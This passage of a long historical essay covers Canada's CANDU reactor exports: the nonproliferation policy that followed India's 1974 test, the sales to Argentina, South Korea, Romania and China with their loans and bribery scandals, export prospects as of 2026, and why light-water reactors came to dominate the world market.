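Four days after the test, Canada suspended shipments of nuclear equipment and material to India and told AECL to stop work on the reactor projects. In December 1974 the cabinet approved a stricter policy for all customers. Buyers had to promise not to use Canadian material, equipment or technology in any nuclear explosive, whatever its stated purpose. They also needed Canada's consent to reprocess Canadian material, enrich uranium beyond 20% or pass items to another country. If IAEA safeguards lapsed, Canada could apply its own.

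Canada spent two years trying to persuade India to accept these terms. India would agree to safeguards only on the two Rajasthan reactors, and Canada formally ended cooperation on 18 May 1976, the second anniversary of the explosion.

In December 1976 the government went further and limited sales to countries that had ratified the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just those supplied by Canada. This closed the gap that India had used, since a buyer could no longer keep one reactor under inspection and make plutonium in another.

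Canada also ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in 1976, under rules it had written in response to India's 1974 test. Pakistan had not tested a device, and KANUPP was under IAEA safeguards, but the Pakistani government would not open its whole nuclear programme to inspection.

By Bratt's figures, Canada's immediate losses from the new policy included $12 million in heavy-water sales, a $6 million generator for India, a $3.5 million fuel factory for Pakistan and more than $1 million in spare parts. Canada also interrupted uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community while it renegotiated their safeguards.

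The policy had effects beyond South Asia. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to show that Canada would supply uranium to Italy and a reactor to South Korea only if each country ratified the NPT. Both did so in 1975. O'Mahoney quotes an American intelligence report from March 1975 that describes ratification as a general Canadian requirement, but Canada did not announce its formal rule until December 1976. Canada was probably applying the condition case by case before then.

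Canada and six other countries also began meeting in London in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States led the effort, which aimed to stop buyers from playing exporters off against one another. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, called for safeguards on exported items and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the group did not make full-scope safeguards a general condition until 1992. Until then Canada was selling under stricter rules than some of its competitors.

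### India and Pakistan without Canada

Canada's withdrawal delayed the second Rajasthan reactor until 1981 but did not stop it. India already had the drawings, and Canada could not take them back, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight AI model that others have downloaded. By 1996 India had built six more reactors of about 200 megawatts from the same basic design. It later enlarged the design to 540 and then 700 megawatts. By the spring of 2025 it had put 19 reactors of this family into service, not counting the two that Canada had helped build.

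The early results were poor. The first Rajasthan reactor developed cracks in an end shield, and India cut its rated output to 100 megawatts. The two reactors at Kalpakkam, near Madras, took 17 and 15 years from order to operation. In 1993 a turbine fire at Narora, in northern India, blacked out the station and disabled its safety systems, and operators improvised a way to cool the reactor. India could build the reactors without Canada, but it no longer had easy access to other operators' experience.

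India was also short of heavy water. According to Choi, it secretly bought 130 to 150 tons of Chinese heavy water through a German broker between 1982 and 1987, about a third of what a CANDU 6 needs. Domestic plants eventually ended the shortage.

India's American reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, were light-water reactors, and India had agreed to run them only on American enriched fuel. When Washington asked for full-scope safeguards in return for more fuel, India refused and turned to France, which took over the supply in the early 1980s and kept Tarapur running. The Rajasthan reactors did not need a replacement supplier because they could use Indian uranium.

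Canada trained 32 Pakistani staff between 1966 and 1970, and by the summer of 1973 Pakistan's atomic commission could operate and maintain KANUPP, the country's only CANDU reactor, by itself. The commission later learned to make the fuel too. The reactor closed on 1 August 2021, 50 years after it first started up. Pakistan's first nuclear weapons used highly enriched uranium from centrifuges, not plutonium from KANUPP, which shows that a country can avoid enrichment in its power programme and still develop it for bombs.

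Canada slowly relaxed its boycott. In 1989 the CANDU Owners Group admitted India and Pakistan to its information exchange. In 1994 a former president of AECL's CANDU division warned the IAEA that a pressure tube at Rajasthan could burst at any time, and Canadian and Indian engineers met to discuss the danger. Safety was a good reason to talk, though CCNR points out that AECL also hoped to win the repair work.

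The larger change came in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. Canada and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 27 June 2010. An Indian summary, *Note on Agreement and MOUs Signed with Canada During India's PM's Visit* (2010), lists uranium supply, reactor design and waste management among the subjects the agreement covers. The agreement took effect on 20 September 2013, according to Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development Canada's *Nuclear* (2013). India had still not signed the NPT or opened its military facilities to inspection, so Canada had made an exception to its 1976 rule, which India's 1974 test had prompted.

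The renewed trade has been mainly in uranium. In 2015 the Canadian mining company Cameco agreed to sell India about 7 million pounds of uranium concentrate over five years. In November 2025, after a long diplomatic quarrel, the two prime ministers said their governments were discussing further long-term supply. India has not bought another CANDU and has little reason to, since it builds its own version.

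### Negligence, or a sale someone else would have made

The case for negligence rests largely on what Canadian officials knew at the time. In 1955 they asked for the spent fuel to be returned because they understood the risk, but they then dropped the request. They sold India two power reactors without settling the problem of CIRUS. Bratt argues that commercial and political interests outweighed any concern about proliferation before 1974. The archival history of KANUPP attributes the sale to Pakistan to Cold War diplomacy rather than commerce, and finds that Canadians sincerely believed in nuclear power as a tool of development. Even if their motives were better than Bratt suggests, the safeguards on CIRUS were still weak.

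As early as 1955, Jules Léger, the senior civil servant in Canada's foreign ministry, argued that India would get a reactor from someone and would then produce plutonium anyway. His argument had some merit. Britain supplied highly enriched fuel for India's first research reactor without safeguards, and the Soviet Union signed a cooperation agreement with India in 1961. India also built the Trombay extraction plant largely by itself, and in 1985 it started Dhruva, its own plutonium-producing reactor, which was more than twice as powerful as CIRUS.

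But another seller might not have offered such loose terms. In 1963 India accepted safeguards on Tarapur's fuel and agreed to ask for American permission before extracting plutonium from it. Pakistan accepted IAEA inspection in 1969, when it had no other source of heavy water. In 1956 Canada controlled the reactor design, and the United States was by far the largest producer of heavy water. If both countries had insisted on the same conditions, India would have had to accept inspection, find another supplier or wait until it could build a reactor itself.

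A refusal would probably not have kept India from the bomb permanently, given its scientists, its uranium and its fear of China after 1964. But it could well have delayed the first test by several years, and the plutonium would not have come from a reactor that Canada gave India.

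## Sales to Argentina, South Korea, Romania and China

AECL sold nine CANDU 6 reactors to four countries between 1973 and 1996, far fewer than it had hoped. *Atomic Middle Power*, a doctoral thesis on Canada's nuclear exports (Khazaeli 2018), reports that AECL thought in the 1970s that it had to sell at least two reactors a year to survive. Western Europe was buying American light-water reactors, so AECL looked for customers elsewhere. Canada's federal government lent money to all four buyers.

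### Argentina

When Argentina asked for bids on its second power reactor, the German firm Siemens was already building the country's first, Atucha I, which, like CANDU, used natural uranium and heavy water. Argentina had its own uranium and wanted a nuclear industry that no foreign supplier could shut down. It also refused to sign the NPT, and Canadian officials wondered whether it wanted a bomb. Khazaeli cites the political scientists Jacques Hymans and T. V. Paul, who trace the refusal to a broader policy of self-reliance. A natural-uranium reactor suited both self-reliance and a weapons program, so Argentina's choice of reactor is weak evidence for either aim.

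AECL bid in June 1972 with an Italian partner, Italimpianti. On 20 December 1973 they signed the contract for a 600-megawatt reactor at Embalse, in Córdoba province. CCNR gives the estimated price as C$420 million. Italimpianti received C$270 million of this for marketing the plant and supplying its conventional equipment. AECL's C$150 million covered the following:

| Item | C$ millions |
|---|---|
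| Canadian goods and services | 61 |
| Argentine goods and services | 56 |
| Heavy water | 30 |
| Uranium, if Argentina wanted it | 3 |

Canadian supplies therefore came to at most C$94 million, or 22% of the price. The Export Development Corporation (EDC), the federal export bank, lent Argentina more than that: C$129 million over 25 years, with repayment starting only when the reactor entered service.

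The contract let AECL raise its price for inflation by no more than 25%. Oil prices then jumped, and Argentine inflation reached 300%. By 1975 AECL was heading for a loss of C$200 million, and a military coup in March 1976 interrupted its attempts to renegotiate. In 1977 AECL set aside C$130 million for the loss, and Bratt puts the eventual figure slightly higher. If the ceiling covered AECL's whole C$150 million share, AECL could charge at most C$187.5 million. With a loss of C$130 million, its costs would have been about C$318 million, more than double the original price.

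AECL and Italimpianti had also agreed to split an "agent fee". In April 1974 AECL's president, Lorne Gray, approved depositing $2.4 million in a Swiss bank account. According to CCNR, an Argentine investigation found in 1985 that the money had gone to José Ber Gelbard, the economy minister, who later received another $1.4 million. Bratt gives a similar total, C$4 million, but says the bribes went to officials of Argentina's atomic energy commission.

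After India's test, Canada asked Argentina for stronger safeguards and offered easier financing in return. In January 1976 Argentina accepted international inspection of the reactor and a Canadian veto over reprocessing its fuel, but it still would not sign the NPT. Canada went ahead anyway, and Ross Campbell, the head of AECL, argued that West Germany would get the sale if Canada pulled out.

West Germany won the next order, Atucha II, in 1979. By then Canada required full-scope safeguards, and its foreign minister, Flora MacDonald, had criticised Argentina's human rights record at the United Nations while Argentina was choosing a supplier. Argentina took a more expensive German and Swiss offer with weaker safeguards. Canada's industry minister, Robert de Cotret, told Parliament that delays and cost overruns at Embalse and Argentina's wish for a second supplier had probably counted too.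 But Argentina's willingness to pay more suggests that safeguards mattered most.

The German reactor also used natural uranium, so Argentina could reject Canada's terms without depending on anyone for enriched fuel. The Swiss firm Sulzer built the heavy-water plant in Neuquén that AtkinsRéalis now wants to restart. Argentina also learned to make its own fuel, but it could not easily pay for more reactors, and Atucha II did not start up until 2014. Embalse entered service in 1984, and its owner finished refurbishing it in 2019. In 2015 Argentina agreed to build another CANDU-type reactor, mostly with Chinese money, but dropped the plan three years later.

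### South Korea

South Korea nearly bought natural-uranium reactors from Britain in the late 1960s. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, writes that the British offer appealed to Seoul because it would have reduced Korea's dependence on American enriched fuel. Loans from the US Export-Import Bank and pressure from Washington led Seoul to order an American light-water reactor instead.

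In 1969 President Nixon began reducing American forces abroad, and South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, wanted at least the option of building a bomb. Seoul asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Gheorghe treats both requests as part of one weapons plan. The request for the French plant is much stronger evidence of such a plan than the request for the reactors. Buying a CANDU had a good civilian purpose, since it would reduce reliance on American fuel, but South Korea had little civilian use for separated plutonium because it had not yet opened its first nuclear power station.

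According to Bratt, South Korea ordered its first CANDU reactor, Wolsong 1, in 1973, and the Canadian federal loan was C$560 million. AECL paid its agent, Shaul Eisenberg, C$18.5 million for helping with the sale. More than C$8 million of that went on bribes to senior Korean nuclear officials.

South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. In *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime*, a study based on archives in several countries, Jang (2017) concludes that the decisive pressure came from Canada. The Korean government had agreed to ratify by early March 1975, before the United States applied meaningful pressure. This fits O'Mahoney's finding that Canada made ratification a condition of the reactor sale. The usual account, given by the Korea Economic Institute of America (2026), is instead that Washington used its technical cooperation with Seoul as leverage.

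American pressure mattered more in stopping the French plant. Washington persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation and threatened to cut off funding for the reactors it had already sold Korea. Canada also threatened to withhold the CANDU. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. A second reactor supplier had given South Korea a way to buy less American fuel, but it did not protect Korea from American pressure once Canada also opposed the plant.

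Wolsong 1 entered service in 1983. South Korea ordered a second CANDU in 1990 and two more in 1992, this time without subsidised Canadian loans. Only about 25% of the three reactors' content was Canadian. Bratt thinks the orders probably saved Canada's nuclear industry, because Ottawa had based a seven-year increase in research funding on the 1990 sale going through. The bribery also continued, and senior officials of the Korean utility and of AECL's local agent were jailed after a scandal in 1994.

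By then Korea had chosen a different reactor for most of its fleet. In 1987 it hired the American company Combustion Engineering to help build two light-water reactors and to teach Korean firms how to design them. Korean engineers turned that design into a national standard and then into a larger model. Korea sold four of the larger reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009. It closed Wolsong 1 in 2019, only eight years after replacing its pressure tubes.

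This gave Korea an industry that could build and export reactors, which choosing natural uranium had not done. But Korea still bought enrichment abroad, and its reactor design was American in origin. Westinghouse, which had acquired Combustion Engineering's nuclear business, therefore disputed Korea's right to export the reactor until the two sides settled in January 2025.

### Romania

In December 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a light-water reactor on condition that Romania import Soviet enriched fuel and return the spent fuel. The terms would have given Moscow control over Romania's fuel supply and the plutonium in its spent fuel. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, wanted more freedom from Moscow than these terms allowed.

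Ceaușescu also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Gheorghe found minutes of a March 1967 meeting at which Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that the country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. Ceaușescu later assured Canadian visitors that if Romania ever built them, it would do so without Canada's help. In 1985 Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium from spent fuel, which cannot have come from a Romanian CANDU because none was running then.

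Romania negotiated with suppliers in at least five Western countries and was good at playing them off against each other. The Canadian offer in the late 1960s was so generous that one AECL director asked, "Are we that desperate?" Negotiators mentioned 20 reactors in early talks. In December 1978 the two sides signed a licence for up to four, along with contracts for Canadian engineering and for buying components. Romania ordered two, at Cernavodă on the Danube.

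Khazaeli describes a US$1 billion loan agreed in April 1979, with US$680 million from EDC and US$320 million from commercial banks. Bratt puts EDC's loans at more than C$1.8 billion. Even the full US$1 billion was worth only about C$1.2 billion at the time, so either one account is wrong or the two count different commitments.

Romania also had very little foreign currency with which to repay, so it insisted that Canadian suppliers buy Romanian goods equal in value to what they sold. Under this arrangement, called countertrade, companies that made reactor parts had to find customers for whatever Romania could export. This shifted part of the problem of financing the reactors to firms that knew nothing about selling goods such as steel. A Canadian newspaper reported in the 1980s that 200,000 tons of Romanian steel plate had reached the American and Canadian markets this way in one year.

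EDC had paid out more than C$320 million of the loan by March 1982, when it stopped because it doubted that Romania could repay. The federal government overruled EDC in July 1983, hoping that further lending would help Romania recover and repay. This was risky because even finished reactors would mainly reduce Romania's fuel imports. But stopping would have meant accepting a large loss, since half-built reactors could not help Romania repay anything.

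Because AECL had sold Romania the technology and let it act as its own contractor, much of the work was local. Non-Canadian firms supplied many of the conventional parts. Bratt cites extensive evidence of forced labour at Cernavodă. AECL defended the practice by describing the workers as military conscripts. Quality was also a problem, and Canadian advisers later had to supervise repairs to welded pipes.

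After Ceaușescu fell in 1989, Canada lent another C$315 million to finish construction and put AECL in charge of the first reactor for its first 18 months of operation. That reactor started in 1996, 18 years after the original contracts. The second followed in 2007, 25 years after Romania ordered it. By then Romania had its own fuel factory and heavy-water plant. The two reactors now supply about 20% of the country's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *European Investment Bank agrees to Cernavoda refurb loan* (2026).

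### China

China already enriched uranium and had built its own light-water reactor, so it had less need for a natural-uranium reactor than the other buyers. It probably bought two CANDUs mainly because it needed electricity quickly and was trying out reactors from several countries.

AECL signed the contracts for two reactors at Qinshan, south of Shanghai, in November 1996. A headline in the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* valued the deal at C$4 billion. Canada's natural resources minister, Anne McLellan, said Canada could not subsidise the sale, but EDC provided a C$1.5 billion loan. It put the loan on its "Canada Account", which holds loans too large or too risky for EDC's own books and leaves the risk with the government. The loan had no insurance against political risks such as war or expropriation.

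The government also waived the environmental assessment that Canadian law seemed to require. Ministers said Parliament had never meant the law to cover projects abroad. According to Bratt, the more practical reason given in cabinet briefing notes was that an assessment would put Canada at a disadvantage against other reactor sellers.

AECL and its partners finished the Qinshan reactors ahead of schedule, in 2002 and 2003. Bechtel of the United States and Hitachi of Japan supplied the conventional part of the station, and the Korean utility joined AECL as a junior partner. China later used the reactors to burn uranium recovered from the spent fuel of its light-water stations. This capability did not lead to another CANDU order, and nearly all the reactors China built later were light-water designs.

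### Whether the sales paid for themselves

Bratt's table of federal financing lists these loans for the four buyers:

| Sale | Federal loans, C$ millions |
|---|---|
| Embalse, Argentina | 200 |
| Wolsong 1, South Korea | 560 |
| Cernavodă 1 and 2, Romania | 2,178 |
| Wolsong 2 to 4, South Korea | 0 |
| Qinshan, China | 1,500 |

The loans total C$4.4 billion, but this doesn't measure what the sales cost Canada, because a loan repaid with enough interest costs the lender nothing. The Romanian figure also appears to be the amount Canada approved, not the amount it paid out. For Argentina, Bratt's own text gives only C$130 million, and CCNR's figures for two separate loans total C$154 million.

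The subsidy in a loan depends on the interest rate. If China repaid its C$1.5 billion in 15 equal yearly instalments, Canada would lose C$120 million over the life of the loan for each percentage point by which the rate fell below Canada's own cost of borrowing. If the gap was small, that loss was tolerable for a C$4 billion contract. In the early 1980s, when interest rates were very high, the gap could be enormous. CCNR reports that Canada was apparently ready to borrow at about 16% and lend to Mexico at 7 or 8% for four reactors that might have cost C$6 billion. Mexico cancelled its nuclear plans in June 1982, after Canada had spent an estimated C$50 million on the bid.

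Khazaeli repeats an estimate that each reactor exported could improve Canada's balance of payments by C$1.6 billion if the customer paid. The early sales fell far short of this. AECL lost more at Embalse than the value of all the Canadian goods, services, heavy water and uranium in the order. Canada expected about C$1 billion of business from Romania but had received only C$330 million by 1986, slightly more than EDC had paid out by 1982.

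The economist George Lermer concluded in 1987 that every CANDU sale had lost money, although Canada had gained modestly from its overall investment in the reactor. Less than a decade later, he called federal spending on CANDU "a financial disaster". His 1987 conclusion came before the sale of Wolsong 2 to 4, which had the best terms of any CANDU export because Korea needed no subsidised loan. Those three reactors may well have made money. But Korea could buy on normal terms partly because its own industry could do much of the work, which left Canada a smaller share.

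Exports kept AECL's designers employed after Canadian utilities stopped ordering, and this had some value for the reactors already running in Canada. That is a reasonable argument for accepting a small loss on a sale, but it does not justify the Embalse contract, which AECL signed while Ontario was still building reactors.

### Who became more independent

Argentina gained the most because it could make its own fuel and heavy water for Embalse, and could turn to Germany when it disliked Canada's conditions. Romania avoided relying on Soviet reactor fuel but became dependent on Western credit, and the reactors came too late to help Ceaușescu. South Korea got some protection against an interruption in enriched fuel supplies, although most of its reactors still needed enriched fuel. China was already independent when it bought its reactors.

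Khazaeli links the Argentine and Romanian sales to the "Third Option", Pierre Trudeau's policy of reducing Canada's dependence on trade with the United States after Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on imports in 1971. The policy helps explain why Ottawa accepted such unlikely partners, but AECL's shortage of orders more simply explains why it sought them out. Lorne Gray said that AECL did not like Argentina, but "it happened to be the only game in town."

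The United States still had influence over Canada's CANDU exports. Romania belonged to the Soviet alliance, so the sale needed American approval through a Western committee that controlled trade with communist countries. By 1990, Canada's nuclear industry also depended heavily on whether one Korean utility would buy another reactor.

### Prospects at the end of 2026

AECL completed no further reactor sales after Qinshan. Romania is again the most advanced prospect, having begun building further units at Cernavodă in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2023 Canada offered C$3 billion in export financing to help Romania complete units 3 and 4. The following year Romania hired a group of companies that included AtkinsRéalis to manage engineering, purchasing and construction, but the contract does not commit Romania to finishing the reactors. In its June 2026 strategy, Natural Resources Canada still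 described the two reactors as planned.

The refurbishment of Cernavodă 1 is further along. The European Investment Bank approved €800 million for it in July 2026, and Craciun (2026) reports in *Nuclearelectrica Signs EUR400M Financing Agreement With EIB To Refurbish Unit 1* that the bank and the station's owner signed an agreement for €400 million on 16 November. The work is valuable to Canadian firms, but it extends the life of a reactor Canada had already sold and is not a new sale. The Korean utility, a former CANDU customer, is a partner in the project and now shares the business of maintaining the reactors.

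Türkiye is at a much earlier stage and has not ordered any reactors. In November 2026 AtkinsRéalis signed an agreement with a Turkish state company to study a station of up to six CANDUs totalling 4,500 megawatts. World Nuclear News' *AtkinsRéalis producing study for six-unit Candu plant in Turkey* (2026) reports that the study is due in May and will include a proposed site, a cost estimate and a financing plan. AtkinsRéalis's chief executive, Ian Edwards, expects the company to provide 35 to 40% of the capital cost and Türkiye the rest.

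Türkiye has considered buying CANDUs before. In 1997 the Canadian cabinet approved a C$1.5 billion loan for two reactors there, but the Turkish government cancelled the project in 2000. Russia is now building Türkiye's first nuclear station and will own and operate it, so a CANDU would clearly appeal to Türkiye because it needs no enriched fuel and Turkish firms could help build it. But Türkiye is also talking to China about another station and can bargain with several suppliers, as Romania did.

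Heavy water could be a serious obstacle. Even six CANDU 6s, which are slightly smaller than the planned reactors, would need more than 13 years of full output from Argentina's idle heavy-water plant.

In its strategy, the federal government aims to bring CANDU to at least four new foreign markets by 2040. It promises a new framework for export financing and promotes natural uranium as a way to avoid "politically exposed enrichment markets". Canada entered six foreign markets for its power reactors between 1963 and 1996, but none in the 30 years since. To meet the target, it would have to enter a new one about every three and a half years.

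## Why light-water reactors won the world market

AECL found few foreign customers partly because most utilities had already settled on light-water reactors. In a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian wrote that by the end of 1975 only CANDU "survived as potential competition". Britain and France had spent 15 years promoting gas-cooled graphite reactors, but France made the last sale, to Spain, in 1967.

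Light-water reactors may have won because they were cheaper, or because they had an early lead that other designs could not catch up with. A better design could overcome a difference in cost, but perhaps not an early lead.

### Cowan's theory of technological lock-in

The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that an inferior technology can take over a market when each sale makes it more attractive to the next buyer. Builders learn from experience, which lowers costs, and buyers find out how well the technology works, which lowers their risk. In Cowan's model, choosing a technology is like choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. If one machine pays well early on, a gambler may sensibly keep playing it and never learn that another pays better.

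Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing a first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing a second plant cut it by another 4%. Suppose a light-water plant initially costs $100 and a rival design costs $90. After two light-water plants, the next one costs $100 × 0.88 × 0.96, or about $84, so a utility seeking the cheapest plant will choose light water again. If the first two orders had gone to the rival, its cost would have fallen to about $76 and it would have kept the market.

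The US Navy placed the first orders for light-water reactors. Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, chose light water for submarines before other studies were finished. When his aircraft-carrier reactor project was in danger, he proposed continuing the work as a civilian power station, which became Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. By the end of 1960, 13 nuclear ships had been launched and 33 more were under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric had also finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. Canada's 20-megawatt prototype did not start until 1962.

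Washington then subsidised sales abroad, but only of reactor types tested in the United States, which greatly helped the same two companies. The fuel was cheap too, because every sale of enrichment contained a subsidy. GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Services Pricing* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the law let the government recover its own costs but not charge for other items that a private company would have included in its price.

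In 1963 General Electric announced the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey at a fixed price and promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the AEC's figure from the year before. This was a "turnkey" contract, under which the manufacturer pays for any overrun, so the utility takes much less risk. American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. European buyers took these orders as evidence that light water worked, and their willingness to give up their own designs reassured American utilities.

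Most of these buyers relied on forecasts. Bupp and Derian found that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

Regulation then made it harder to switch to another design. In *A Survey of Considerations Involved in Introducing CANDU Reactors*, Till, Bohn and colleagues (1977) examined for the US government what it would take to build CANDUs in the United States. They did not doubt that the reactors were safe enough. But American rules had developed around light-water reactors and had never been applied to features such as the zirconium tubes that hold the pressurized coolant inside a CANDU's core. The country would also have needed more heavy-water plants.

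Bratt, in *Re-igniting the Atom* (2010), describes a similar barrier in other countries, where regulators tend to know the local design best, so approving a different one takes extra time and money. Countries with their own reactor manufacturers also kept foreign competitors out, which left the developing world as the main open market. This helps explain why AECL spent so much effort on customers with poor credit.

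### Whether light-water reactors were simply cheaper

If light-water reactors had won on price alone, Cowan's theory would not be needed to explain their success. They save on construction because their cores are compact and they need no heavy water or separate piping for hundreds of pressure tubes. Even Atomic Insights' *Pressurized Heavy Water*, which is sympathetic to CANDU, puts CANDU's construction cost 10 to 20% above that of a comparable light-water reactor.

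Till and colleagues compared Pickering's first four reactors with American light-water reactors that opened at about the same time. These are their costs in mills per kilowatt-hour, assuming that every reactor produced 75% of its maximum output:

| Cost | Pickering | Five Commonwealth Edison reactors | Indian Point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 7.20 | 3.88 | 6.01 |
| Heavy water, including replacement | 1.94 | 0 | 0 |
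| Operation and maintenance | 1.10 | 2.02 | 1.28 |
| Fuel | 0.98 | 2.01 | 3.49 |
| Total | 11.22 | 7.91 | 10.78 |

Till and colleagues concluded that they could not establish a significant cost difference between CANDU and light-water reactors. This was cautious, since Commonwealth Edison's light-water reactors in Illinois were about 30% cheaper than Pickering. However, Pickering was the first large CANDU station, and manufacturers had sold many of the early American plants on turnkey terms, so their prices did not reflect the full cost of building them. Till and colleagues also give a total of 11.19 for Indian Point 2, although the items they list add up to 10.78.

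Zion 1, the newest of the Illinois reactors, cost about $250 per kilowatt. Pickering cost $364, or $298 without its heavy water, so heavy water made up more than half the difference.

Whether a CANDU's cheaper fuel could make up for its higher construction cost depended largely on the cost of borrowing. Till and colleagues charged 16% of the capital cost each year, a rate suited to private American utilities. At that rate, an extra $150 per kilowatt adds 3.7 mills per kilowatt-hour, well above the 1 to 2 mills saved on fuel. At 8%, roughly what a public utility would pay each year on a 30-year loan at 7% interest, the same $150 adds only 1.8 mills. A private utility in Illinois and a public one in Ontario could therefore have sensibly chosen different reactors.

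The timing of the orders supports Cowan. If light-water reactors won the market because they were cheaper, buyers should have been able to see the advantage before they ordered. Cowan cites a 1954 survey by Theodore Stern that put boiling-water reactors, a light-water type, at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour and pressurised-water reactors at 6.8. The fast breeder, an experimental type, came between them at 6.5. Stern warned that even the most expensive type, at 10.3 mills, might be within the margin of error. In 1957 W. B. Lewis of Chalk River was still debating the merits of natural and enriched uranium with an engineer from Westinghouse.

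Later construction costs are a problem for the theory, because learning should have lowered them. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012) estimates that the cost per kilowatt in France rose by a factor of about 2.5 after inflation, even before the last four reactors. France had close to ideal conditions for learning, because one utility ordered standard designs in bulk.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier research, mostly on the United States and France, covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs from seven countries, including Canada. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, answered that Lovering and colleagues had left out interest and chosen their data selectively.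 Repeat orders probably reduced buyers' doubts more than they reduced costs.

Cowan also writes that light water "is considered inferior", which is harder to defend. Heavy-water reactors had the best operating record up to 1987, when his data end. But Ontario closed seven reactors in the following decade, and by 2004 the average CANDU had a slightly worse lifetime record than the average pressurised-water reactor.

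Utilities ordered many light-water reactors before anyone had run a large one. The reactors' early lead explains this better than their construction cost does, though they were probably somewhat cheaper to build than CANDUs, especially for a company that paid a lot to borrow.

### France, Sweden and Britain

France also began with natural uranium. Bercegol writes in *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* that the country had access to uranium but could enrich very little of it, and that making heavy water took too much energy. French engineers therefore used graphite.

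The American sales campaign reached France in 1965. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025) recounts that the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), and the atomic energy commission, the CEA, studied American reactors together for two years. EDF concluded that a pressurised-water reactor would be 20 to 30% cheaper than the French graphite reactor, even after paying for enrichment. The CEA disputed the figures, and EDF's own workers went on strike in 1969 to defend the French design. President de Gaulle wanted an independent design, so the change waited until he left office that year. EDF began building two American-type reactors at Fessenheim in 1970.

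EDF's estimate is weak evidence against CANDU because EDF was comparing light water with graphite. Official forecasts of construction costs were also too low. According to Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power, the government's 1973 assumption was the lowest it ever used. The first Fessenheim reactor took two years longer than expected, and the 1977 assumption was 30% higher than the 1973 one.

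Even so, the switch gave France a far larger fleet than Canada's. After the 1973 oil shock, EDF ordered 16 reactors in one year. Framatome, which Westinghouse partly owned, built them under an American licence, while EDF controlled the engineering and allowed only small changes. Grubler puts average construction time at 76 months, compared with 108 for a sample of American reactors. France's reactors produced 373 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*. That is more than four times Canada's output, and more than twice as much per person.

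France later paid to become independent of Westinghouse. Grubler estimates that construction costs per kilowatt rose 22% when French industry reworked the American 1,300-megawatt design, and at least another 31% with the first wholly French design. He blames the redesigns much more than new safety rules. Works in Progress gives more weight to regulation after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and to falling demand for new stations. Grubler's explanation fits the timing of the first increase better, since France started building the reworked reactors in 1979, well before Chernobyl.

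France also had a head start on making its own enriched fuel. In 1957 its parliament had approved money for an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, mainly for weapons and submarines, and experience with that plant later helped France build a commercial one. Canada had no weapons programme to pay for a first enrichment plant.

Sweden completed a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Ågesta in 1964 and planned to fuel a series of larger ones with domestic uranium. In 1970 it abandoned the next reactor, at Marviken, before loading any fuel. The engineering company ASEA had meanwhile designed a boiling-water reactor without an American licence. ASEA and its nuclear subsidiary supplied nine of Sweden's twelve commercial power reactors and two in Finland. Like Canada, Sweden could still design its own reactors, and it built more of them per person, but it had to buy enrichment abroad.

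Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors but changed the fuel. *Why British nuclear flopped* describes the country's first commercial type, Magnox, which burned natural uranium inside a magnesium alloy. In 1965 the government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor as the successor. It ran hotter, so its designers encased the fuel in steel, which absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to work.

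Britain could enrich uranium at Capenhurst, so using enriched fuel did not make it dependent on the United States. Construction was the bigger problem. Works in Progress puts the programme 50% over budget and years behind schedule. Three groups of companies built the stations to different designs, while Ontario Hydro kept to two basic sizes of CANDU. Cowan notes that the British reactors had become very reliable by the late 1980s, but no other country had bought one.

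Britain nearly adopted a reactor much closer to CANDU. It opened a 92-megawatt heavy-water prototype in 1967 and chose the design for its next stations in 1974, but dropped it four years later. Britain then built two more advanced gas-cooled stations before turning to an American-type pressurised-water reactor at Sizewell B.

### How dependable American fuel was

A country that chose light water needed to be sure of getting enriched uranium for decades. In the early 1970s this still mostly meant relying on Washington. The AEC estimated that its plants could supply only about 290,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. In July 1973 it had contracts for 107,000 megawatts, of which 26,000 were foreign.

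Enrichment contracts then tripled in about a year. According to a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the licensing of American reactors, they had reached 323,000 megawatts by the summer of 1974, and the AEC stopped taking orders. The AEC had offered some customers conditional contracts, listed in a GAO report, which may explain how the total exceeded its stated limit. Existing contracts remained in force, but utilities planning new reactors could not sign enrichment contracts for about five years.

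Bratt lists only one foreign order for AECL between 1974 and 1979, from Romania, though this should have been a good time to sell reactors that needed no enrichment. India had tested its nuclear device in May 1974, and Canada was tightening its export rules while its heavy-water plants were in trouble.

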